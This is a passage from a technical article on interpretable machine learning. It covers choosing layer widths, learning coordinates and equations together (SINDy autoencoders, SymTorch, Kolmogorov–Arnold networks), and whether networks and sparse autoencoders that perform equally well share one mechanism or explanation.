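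On data about hourly bike rentals, the two-bit model mainly separated commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It distinguished hot from cold weather to some extent, but did not use the season or whether it was a working day. With four bits, the model took working days into account and distinguished the morning commute from the evening commute. It was about as accurate as an additive model built from neural networks, which had a typical error of 100 rentals. With 8 to 16 bits, the model used almost all the information about the hour and separated winter from the other seasons. The lowest error in the series was 38 rentals, close to the 36 of an unrestricted model.

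This method remains accurate because it doesn't restrict how the network combines the inputs. But this also means that a reader learns only which distinctions the model receives, not how it uses them. The two-bit model treats commuting hours differently from the night, but the channels don't show which of the two it predicts more rentals for. Murphy and Bassett therefore recommend combining the method with others. For example, an analyst could use it to find the important inputs and then fit an additive model to those alone.

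### Choosing a width when the right number is unknown

If theory gives the number of quantities the layer must represent, the developer should start with that width, such as three units for a force in space or one for an energy. If it doesn't, the developer should start with a layer that is clearly too wide, because its loss shows how accurate the narrower versions should be.

The developer then retrains the wide network with an L1 penalty on the layer's activations and ranks the units by how much they vary across examples. A large gap in the ranking, like the one in the dark matter network, suggests setting the width to the number of units above the gap. If there is no gap, or if the remaining units make no sense, the developer can prune units or try smaller layers one by one. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* recommends reducing the width until the loss changes.

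Suppose the held-out errors for widths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 are 0.90, 0.31, 0.051, 0.050 and 0.050, and repeated runs with the same width differ by about 0.002. The developer should choose three units, since a fourth makes no measurable difference and removing the third makes the error six times as large. Each width needs several runs because a narrow network can fail to train well even when its width is right. If that happens, the wide network with an L1 penalty may be a better way to get readable units.

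The smallest accurate width may still be too narrow to interpret, because a flexible next layer can extract several quantities from one unit. To check, the developer can retrain with a simpler next layer or with a little noise added to the units. If the model then loses accuracy with three units but not with four or five, the extra units are probably worth having. Testing under new conditions, such as a different number of particles, can reveal other shortcuts that depend on the training data.

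When a layer's units represent named concepts, the developer can round each unit's value to yes or no and check how much the model's accuracy changes. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large change as a sign that the concept list is incomplete or irrelevant, and asking experts to improve it. If the experts can't name what is missing, the developer can add unnamed units, but should tell users how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

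## Learning simpler intermediate features to make the whole readable

A layer can have the right width and still hold features that make the rest of the model longer than necessary. Suppose a satellite circles the Earth every 90 minutes, 6,700 km from its centre. After t minutes, its position in Cartesian coordinates is x = 6,700 cos(4t) and y = 6,700 sin(4t), with angles in degrees. In polar coordinates, with distance r from the centre and angle θ, it is r = 6,700 and θ = 4t. Both versions use two numbers, so a bottleneck two units wide allows either, but the polar version is simpler.

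Models built on the coordinates become simpler too. A decision tree needs one test on r to tell whether a satellite is within 7,000 km of the centre. A tree that tests x and y has to approximate a circle with horizontal and vertical steps, and it needs more leaves for a closer fit.

### Dividing the search for a formula

Good features also make formulas easier to find. Cranmer and colleagues give an example in which the output depends on 100 measurements through

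output = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀)),

where f and g are both unknown. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search has to consider every pair, which makes 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network with the same structure supplies the missing values in the middle, so the search can fit a formula to g alone and then to f alone. That leaves only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million candidates a second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches 33 minutes.

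Symbolic regression programs don't try every formula, so the real saving may be different. The saving also depends on what the network learned. If a single unit passes on a quantity s, the network could instead pass on s³ + s and undo the change afterwards. Its predictions would be just as accurate, but the formula for undoing the change contains square roots and cube roots. Adding up 100 values, as in the example, rules out this kind of distortion for the same reason that it made the particle messages linear in the forces. When formulas are fitted separately, errors in one also affect the others, so Cranmer and colleagues refit all the constants together at the end.

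### Learning coordinates and equations of motion together

Often nobody knows which coordinates will give short equations, and the measurements may be raw data, such as the pixels of a video. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find the coordinates and the equations at the same time.

Their network is an autoencoder. An encoder turns the measurements, x, into a few features, z, and a decoder rebuilds the measurements from the features. The equations come from a library of candidate terms, such as 1, z₁, z₁² and z₁z₂. Each feature's rate of change is a weighted sum of these terms, and training adjusts the weights, or coefficients. Fitting sparse equations from a library in this way is an earlier method known as SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). The full objective is

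reconstruction error + λ₁ × error in ẋ + λ₂ × error in ż + λ₃ × L1 penalty,

where a dot means a rate of change.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Squared difference between the measurements and the decoder's version of them |
| Error in ẋ | Squared difference between the measurements' true rate of change and the one that the equations and decoder imply |
| Error in ż | Squared difference between the features' rate of change and the one that the equations give |
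| L1 penalty | Average absolute value of the coefficients |

With only the last two terms, the encoder could give every feature a constant value, and equations with no terms would predict the features perfectly. The reconstruction error rules out this solution because the decoder can't rebuild changing measurements from constants. The error in ẋ also rules it out. Champion and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in one of their experiments.

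Every 500 passes through the data, training also permanently deletes any term with a coefficient smaller than 0.1, to help the L1 penalty remove terms. The final 1,000 passes use only the remaining terms and no penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty caused. But the penalty depends on the features' scale. If a feature follows ż = z² and the encoder makes it ten times as large, the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.1, although the equation is no simpler.

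### Different coordinates for the same law

Champion and colleagues first tested the method on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection whose motion is chaotic. With the usual constants, its equations are

ż₁ = −10z₁ + 10z₂

ż₂ = 28z₁ − z₂ − z₁z₃

ż₃ = −2.67z₃ + z₁z₂.

The researchers mixed the three variables and their cubes into 128 measurements and gave the network only the measurements and their rates of change. The library contained every product of up to three features, which made 60 possible coefficients. The model they highlight kept seven:

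ż₁ = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

ż₂ = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

ż₃ = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂.

These look like a different law. There is a constant in the third equation, and z₁ no longer appears by itself in the second. But replacing z₂ with −0.917z₂ and z₃ with 0.524z₃ − 2.665 gives

ż₁ = −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂

ż₂ = 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃

ż₃ = −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂.

This is the Lorenz system with slightly different constants. Measuring all three features in units 5.5 times smaller would turn the 5.5s into 1s. The network had learned the right law with a different zero point and different units. Counting terms can't show which version is better, because both have seven. The L1 penalty and the deletions do discourage mixing the features together, because that would usually add terms.

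Champion and colleagues could choose the right substitution because they already knew the Lorenz equations. With an unknown system, a scientist might not notice that two runs had found the same law.

Runs can also differ in how many terms their models have, as well as in their coordinates. Of ten runs with different starting weights, two gave models with seven terms, two gave ten, one gave 11 and five gave at least 15. All ten models explained more than 99% of the variation in the measurements and in their rates of change. The ten-term models were slightly more accurate than the seven-term ones, but Champion and colleagues highlighted the seven-term version because both had very low errors.

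In another test, the measurements were the 2,601 pixels of a simulated video of a pendulum, and the network had a single feature. Five of ten runs found the correct equation, z̈ = −sin z, where two dots mean acceleration, and these runs were also the most accurate. One run found an equation for a simple linear oscillation, which had a fairly low prediction error but produced a visibly different swing when the researchers simulated it. The other four had an extra term. The correct equation leaves little freedom in the feature's units, because if the feature were twice the angle, the equation would be z̈ = −2 sin(z/2), and sin(z/2) isn't in the library.

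The third test used images of a spiral wave. Three runs modelled it as a linear oscillation and six as a nonlinear one, with similar errors. All the images came from a single starting state, so the data may not be enough to distinguish between the two.

The method needs almost noise-free data, because noise makes rates of change hard to estimate. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a step that removes noise before the network learns coordinates.

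### Counting the encoder as well as the formula

Seven terms are easy to read, but anyone who wants to get from the 128 measurements to those terms also needs the encoder. The total is

complexity(inputs → features) + complexity(features → output).

Based on the layer sizes that Champion and colleagues list, the Lorenz encoder has 10,435 weights and biases (constants that units add to their sums). The pendulum encoder has 343,425, though the pendulum equation has a single term.

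An invented example shows how much complexity the formula's length can leave out. Suppose a lender has four equally accurate models of risk. For simplicity, each weight in a network and each node in a formula counts as one unit in the table, although bits would be a fairer measure.

| Model | Inputs to features | Features to output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network computes the risk | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
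| A network computes z, and risk = z | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| A network computes u and v, and risk = 2u + v | 10,000 | 5 | 10,005 |
| u = debt ÷ income, v = balance ÷ credit limit, and risk = 2u + v | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Any network can have a one-node formula, because a developer can call its output a feature. The last two models have the same formula, but only the final one lets a loan officer work out the risk by hand. In the others, nearly all the complexity is still in the network.

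Champion and colleagues penalised only the equations, so training did not favour a small encoder. A much smaller one would have been enough for the Lorenz data. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the three variables and their cubes, and each variable can be written as a weighted sum of the measurements. An encoder with 3 × 128 = 384 weights could therefore recover all three variables exactly.

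### When moving the complexity still helps

Moving complexity into a feature can reduce the total complexity if several formulas use the feature. The satellite's distance, r = √(x² + y²), takes eight nodes to write. Defining it as a feature and using it once takes nine nodes, but using it ten times takes 18 instead of 80. The same is true when a network computes the features. If the lender uses one 10,000-weight encoder for ten five-node formulas, the total is 10,050 weights and nodes, compared with 100,000 weights for ten separate networks.

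Champion and colleagues suggest that when an encoder fails on new data, a researcher could keep the terms of the equations and retrain only the network, which is much easier than finding the right terms again.

Moving complexity also helps when people can check each feature separately. A person could check the pendulum encoder by measuring the angle in a few hundred video frames and comparing it with the feature, without reading any of the 343,425 weights. The result holds only for conditions like those tested, and a feature that tracks the angle can still carry other information. Replacing the feature with the measured angle in the formula would show whether the formula relies on that other information.

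If nobody can name or measure the features, a reader learns much less from the formula, because it shows how the features combine but not what they are.

### Replacing parts of a trained network

*SymTorch*, a software package released in February 2026, makes it easier to replace part of a network with formulas. It records the inputs and outputs of the chosen part, runs symbolic regression on them, and replaces that part with the resulting formulas. The rest of the network can then continue training to correct for the change.

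This works well when the part has few inputs and a clear job. In one test, the developers trained a network on just ten temperatures from a heated rod, with a penalty for violating the heat equation. SymTorch turned the network into sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t), where x is position and t is time. The exact solution is sin(πx) × e^(−1.974t).

The developers repeated the Lorenz test with simpler measurements, ten random weighted sums of the three variables. Their encoder had only 33 weights and biases, and each formula could have at most 35 nodes. The whole description was much smaller than the encoder that Champion and colleagues used, but the formulas were harder to recognise. The first has nine terms when multiplied out, more than all three Lorenz equations together. The formulas were probably harder to recognise because training penalised the squares of the features and their rates of change,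 and an L2 penalty like this doesn't favour one rotation of the features over another.

On the training path, the formulas had about twice the squared error of the network they replaced. But they were much more accurate when averaged over 200 new starting points, probably because the network had overfitted to the training path.

Language models are much harder to replace with formulas. The developers tried to replace the neuron layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. Each neuron layer takes 1,536 inputs, which is too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 weighted sums and the outputs to eight. The table shows the effect of changing the layers that mattered least. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, and higher perplexity means worse predictions.

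| Layers changed | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with layers removed | Gain in speed with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

Compressing the inputs and outputs of a single layer did as much harm as replacing it with formulas, so compression caused nearly all the loss. Removing the layer was only slightly worse, which means the formulas recovered only about a fifth of what it contributed. In the model's second layer, however, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, but adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. The developers fitted each layer separately, so the formulas couldn't adjust to errors from other layers.

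Replacing a layer reduces total complexity. The two compression steps need about 61,000 weights, compared with about 41 million in the original layer. But the formulas still aren't readable in a useful sense, because their variables are unnamed mixtures of 1,536 activations.

Named variables don't guarantee a readable formula either. The developers asked another language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to add pairs of three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. The chosen formula contained a sine and the fraction 1/(x₀ − 70.16). The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was also on the accuracy-complexity front. But the selection rule was to choose the formula with the largest drop in log error per node, and that was a longer one that also fitted the model's mistakes.

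### Networks made of curves

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a design introduced in *KAN* (2024), every part is a function that a person can plot. Each connection has its own adjustable curve, and each unit only adds up the results:

y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

For example, exp(sin(πx) + y²) needs three curves. One turns x into sin(πx), another turns y into y², and the third applies the exponential to their sum. If the inputs have clear meanings, the curves describe the whole model, with no separate encoder to explain.

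Large networks of this kind are still hard to read, so developers penalise the number of active curves. The L1 penalty adds up the average absolute output of each curve. *KAN* reports that this was not enough and adds an entropy penalty, which is lower when a few curves account for most of the total. Two curves of size 1 have the same L1 penalty as one of size 2 and one of size 0, but an entropy of 0.69 instead of 0. After training, the developer removes the weak curves and tries to replace the rest with standard functions.

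*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that each replacement has the form c × f(ax + b) + d, where f is a function such as a sine or an exponential. This expression has ten nodes, so even ten remaining curves produce a formula of about 100 nodes.

Choosing the right function for each curve is also difficult. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) points out that several functions may fit the same curve almost equally well over the range of the data. A different random start can therefore change the choice, and a mistake in one curve affects those that follow. Their method tries each function inside the network, briefly retrains everything and keeps the function that gives the lowest overall loss. This reduced the median test error by up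 to 99.8%. But the method is slow, needing 10,000 steps for ten curves with 20 candidate functions and 50 training steps per trial, so they also developed a faster version that uses gates to learn the choices during training.

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) also includes standard functions from the start and uses an objective inspired by description length. The resulting models were often far smaller, with competitive accuracy on real data.

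### Short formulas over named concepts

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with ordinary symbolic regression in models that predict named concepts first. In their system, one network predicts the concepts from an image or text, and another, the selector, chooses one of a few formulas to turn the concepts into an answer. The researchers first train small neural networks in place of the formulas, then use symbolic regression to replace each network with a formula and fine-tune the whole system.

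The table shows results on four tasks: calculating a function of a shape's position, finding the horizontal position of a pendulum, doing arithmetic with two handwritten digits, and solving word problems. Errors are average absolute errors, and the node counts cover all the formulas in a model.

| Task | Error, symbolic regression | Error, Kolmogorov–Arnold | Nodes, symbolic regression | Nodes, Kolmogorov–Arnold | Nodes, true formulas |
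|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape position | 1.02 | 0.91 | 13.2 | 113.8 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.6 | 101.6 | 6 |
| Digit arithmetic | 2.92 | 4.47 | 12.0 | 267.0 | 16 |
| Word problems | 1.33 | 0.96 | 25.0 | 891.2 | 24 |

The Kolmogorov–Arnold networks were more accurate on three of the four tasks, but their formulas were about 9 to 36 times as long. Some of the extra length comes from the setup. The pendulum network started with 18 curves, although the true formula, 8 sin θ + 10, needs only one. De Santis and colleagues say that these networks were harder to tune, but don't conclude that they are inherently worse.

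The choice of operators also affects a formula's length. In a separate pendulum experiment, formulas with only addition, subtraction and multiplication averaged 19.3 nodes and had an error of 2.12. With sines and other functions available, six nodes were enough for an error of 0.46. The small neural network had the same error with 706 nodes. But the six-node formula may be no easier to read for someone who doesn't know what a sine is.

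These counts exclude the concept predictor and the large pretrained network that processes the images. People can at least check the concepts, because each has a known correct value. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the correct values, the symbolic models' error on these tasks fell almost to zero, so the mistakes had come mainly from the concept predictor rather than the formulas.

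The selector is harder to check. In the digit task, the concepts are the two digits and the formulas include addition and multiplication, so the selector has to recognise the operation in the image. It is an ordinary neural network that nobody can read, which De Santis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They add that the formula search takes a lot of computation, especially with many concepts or operators, and that the developer has to decide in advance how many formulas the model can use.

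## Neural networks that perform equally well by different mechanisms

Champion and colleagues trained ten accurate networks on the Lorenz data, and the resulting equations had from seven to at least 15 terms. A complexity penalty favours the seven-term equations. It helps less when two networks of similar size reach the same answers by different steps. It can also be hard to tell whether the steps differ, because two networks with very different weights can still work in the same way.

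### Changes to the weights that leave the output the same

Reordering hidden units, rescaling a ReLU unit and rotating the units between two linear layers can all leave a network's output the same. The table shows how each change affects three penalties.

| Change | Count of nonzero weights | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Same | Changes | Changes |
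| Rotating units between two linear layers | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same |

Reordering the units doesn't change any of the three penalties. This doesn't make a network harder to interpret, but anyone comparing two networks has to match up their units first.

Networks that differ only in these ways give the same output for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Other networks reach the same loss with neurons that compute different things.

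### Neurons with one meaning or several

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built a task in which they knew what the neurons ought to detect. Each of the 512 features was present in an example with probability 1/64, so about eight were present at a time. Each feature that was present had a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the strengths from these. In the main experiments, the network had 1,024 ReLU neurons, enough to give every feature its own.

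To measure specialisation, the researchers switched on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds equally to four features scores 0.25. They called a neuron monosemantic (responding to only one feature) if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the training steps) ended with the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to a large share of the features. The different solutions remained even though the researchers generated new examples for every training step, which gave the networks effectively unlimited data. Parikh lists this kind of multiplicity, in which the loss has several separate minima, among the structural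 causes that more data can't remove.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.3 stays at zero until its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.3, so it can filter out faint traces of other features left by the compression. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active and the loss had no gradient, so they slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond. They stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a comparable loss. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of inputs.

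At its best setting, an L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well as the negative biases, and a developer can use both. A stronger penalty raised the loss, and a weaker one left more polysemantic neurons. The penalty changes which solution has the lowest total of loss and penalty, while the negative biases steer training towards a solution that was already as good as the others.

Neither method removes the need for enough neurons. Networks that started with negative biases had a slightly higher loss than ordinary ones at 256 to 512 neurons, and a slightly lower loss above 512. This fits the distillation experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which a narrower layer mixed unrelated meanings. Specialisation also disappeared when too many features were present at once, with almost no monosemantic neurons left at about 128 features per example, twice the number of inputs.

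On a harder task, where the networks had to compute the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks were easier to read and also had a lower loss. In the first task, the loss was the same whether or not a network was monosemantic, so the learning rate or the starting biases determined which kind of network training produced.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Even when the neurons have clear roles, the algorithm can vary between networks. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 10 + 3 = 1. Networks often learn to place the numbers around a circle. If number t sits at 30t degrees, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

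Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to get from these positions to the answer. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. For example, 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Attention can do this, since it multiplies values from one token by weights that depend on another.

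The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The table shows three pairs that add up to 1.

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

The three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle of either direction along that line gives 30°. The network therefore needs to find which line the midpoint is on, which is like finding a pair of opposite pizza slices. It can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

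For each possible answer c, the two algorithms give these scores, and the network picks the highest:

clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The pizza algorithm therefore gives both pairs the same scores, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

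Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair far apart on one circle could be close together on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. A clock network got every sum right with three circles.

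The strength of attention had the most influence on which algorithm a network learned. The researchers mixed ordinary attention with a constant version that treats all tokens equally. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with mostly constant attention the pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock, perhaps because extra width improves the non-attention layers more than it improves attention.

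Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not fully work out how those networks add.

Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights much as an L2 penalty does. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay weakened a second set of circles that had helped with nearly opposite pairs early in training. If so, it removed some redundancy from the pizza networks without determining which algorithm they learned.

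### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as versions of a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if the answer to a sum on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 1.

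The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle has a frequency, which determines the order of the numbers around it. Neurons with the same frequency respond to answers that are close together on their circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one answer with a high total score. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies are enough, with probability ρ, for the correct answer to beat every other by more than δm if

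m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the number of possible answers. For 59 numbers, a 90% probability and a δ of 0.1, five frequencies are enough. For 5,900 numbers, nine are enough. In networks of several designs, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

The choice of complexity measure can determine which version of the algorithm counts as simplest. A penalty on the number of frequencies would favour a network that uses only one. With 59 numbers, such a network would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers 0.994, and McCracken and colleagues found that training rarely ended with such a small gap. The network would need large weights to widen the gap, so a penalty on the size of the weights would not favour this solution.

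Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks. In the first layer, each neuron's input is approximately

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are constants that the neuron learns. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons receive both points separately. Neither case gives the clock's single point on the rim.

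Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two quantities explained more than 99% of the variation within one group of neurons, and they formed the pizza's disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, φ and ψ had almost the same pattern whether attention was ordinary or constant. Only a design that receives the two numbers side by side kept the two points separate. Adding these points gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja's team regards the disc as a reduced form of the same representation.

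Whether this makes the mechanisms the same depends on how much detail a description needs. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to programs that follow the same search method but store their data differently. That comparison is detailed enough to explain how the networks add, but not to predict which sums will be difficult for a particular network. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85, so distance mattered much more in the pizza network. The two 2025 papers share several authors and cover only modular addition, so it is uncertain how often apparent differences between networks would disappear in this way on other tasks.

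### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network has only one correct explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

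They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the neurons. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", which gives the same answers through different intermediate steps. To test whether certain neurons carry out a step, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tried only these two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every such test, including at least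 one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

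XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases could rule out an explanation. A richer task might rule out many more explanations, but the researchers argue that anyone who expects this should have to show it.

A complexity penalty applied during training could also reduce the number of possible circuits. The XOR network has 18 connections, each of which can be kept or deleted, so there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible circuits. If a penalty left only eight connections, there would be 256. Each remaining circuit could still have several interpretations, since removing connections doesn't determine what the neurons mean.

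### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

For language models, researchers often look for meaning in combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a trained model, converts them into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training objective is usually

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

A version called TopK keeps only the k largest features instead of using a penalty. Both versions use sparsity to choose one of many possible descriptions of the activations.

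Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether repeated training produces the same features. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Each feature has one list of weights for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activations. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one and compared the matching lists in each pair. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both lists, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

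Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Recurring features were easier to describe on average, but some that did not recur also had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

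The overlap was larger for ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. It also rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a different model and compared only decoder weights. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

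Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. As a group, they covered a similar region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region along different axes. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where a round cloud of points has no special direction. A researcher can report what the unstable features cover as a group but shouldn't attach much meaning to any one of them.

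### Making the runs agree

More data makes the learned features somewhat more consistent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the full version's, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features would recur. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as the data grow, but only if training finds the best solution and every best solution contains the same features. If several different sets of features are equally good, more data won't determine which set is learned.

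Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small L2 penalty on the weights of TopK autoencoders for the language model Pythia-70M. The share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty left about 90% of all features dead. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. That makes about 600 shared features, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features rose much less than their share did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features would give similar results, but did not test this.

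Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from autoencoders trained in repeated runs, removed duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it had more stable features and reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. They also describe a method by Wang and colleagues that orders the features by requiring the first few to reconstruct the activations as well as they can, then the first few plus the next few, and so on. This removes the freedom to reorder features, which ordinary penalties allow.

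Part of the instability may come from the design of sparse autoencoders. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that most allow only positive activations, so if a model represents hot and cold as opposite directions, the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each. Such pairs break a condition that older theory uses to guarantee a unique solution.

### Whether the simplest explanation should win

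The argument for simplicity is strongest before a model is trained. If a developer can train either of two networks to the same loss, they give up nothing by choosing the one with specialised neurons or fewer connections. The developer is deciding which mechanism the model will have, so the penalty doesn't have to identify the true one.

Simplicity is a weaker guide once a network exists, because its mechanism is fixed and the shortest explanation could describe a different network that gives the same answers. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

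On a more relaxed view, several explanations can be acceptable if they serve their purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to change a network's output can use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change. This view is less satisfactory when the explanations disagree about something that matters, such as what the network will do with an unfamiliar input.

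Alternatively, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every part it leaves out. A circuit that still works after the rest of the network has been deleted would not automatically pass, because the full network may not use it. These stricter tests should eliminate many of the 45,500 readings, but nobody has shown that only one would remain. Some of the remaining readings may also be the same account at different levels of detail, as McCracken and colleagues argue for the clock and the pizza.

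For most purposes, it makes sense to use a complexity penalty to choose the network and causal tests to choose its explanation. If several explanations pass the tests, the researcher can report the predictions they share and treat any predictions on which they differ as undecided.

### Comparing mechanisms across training runs

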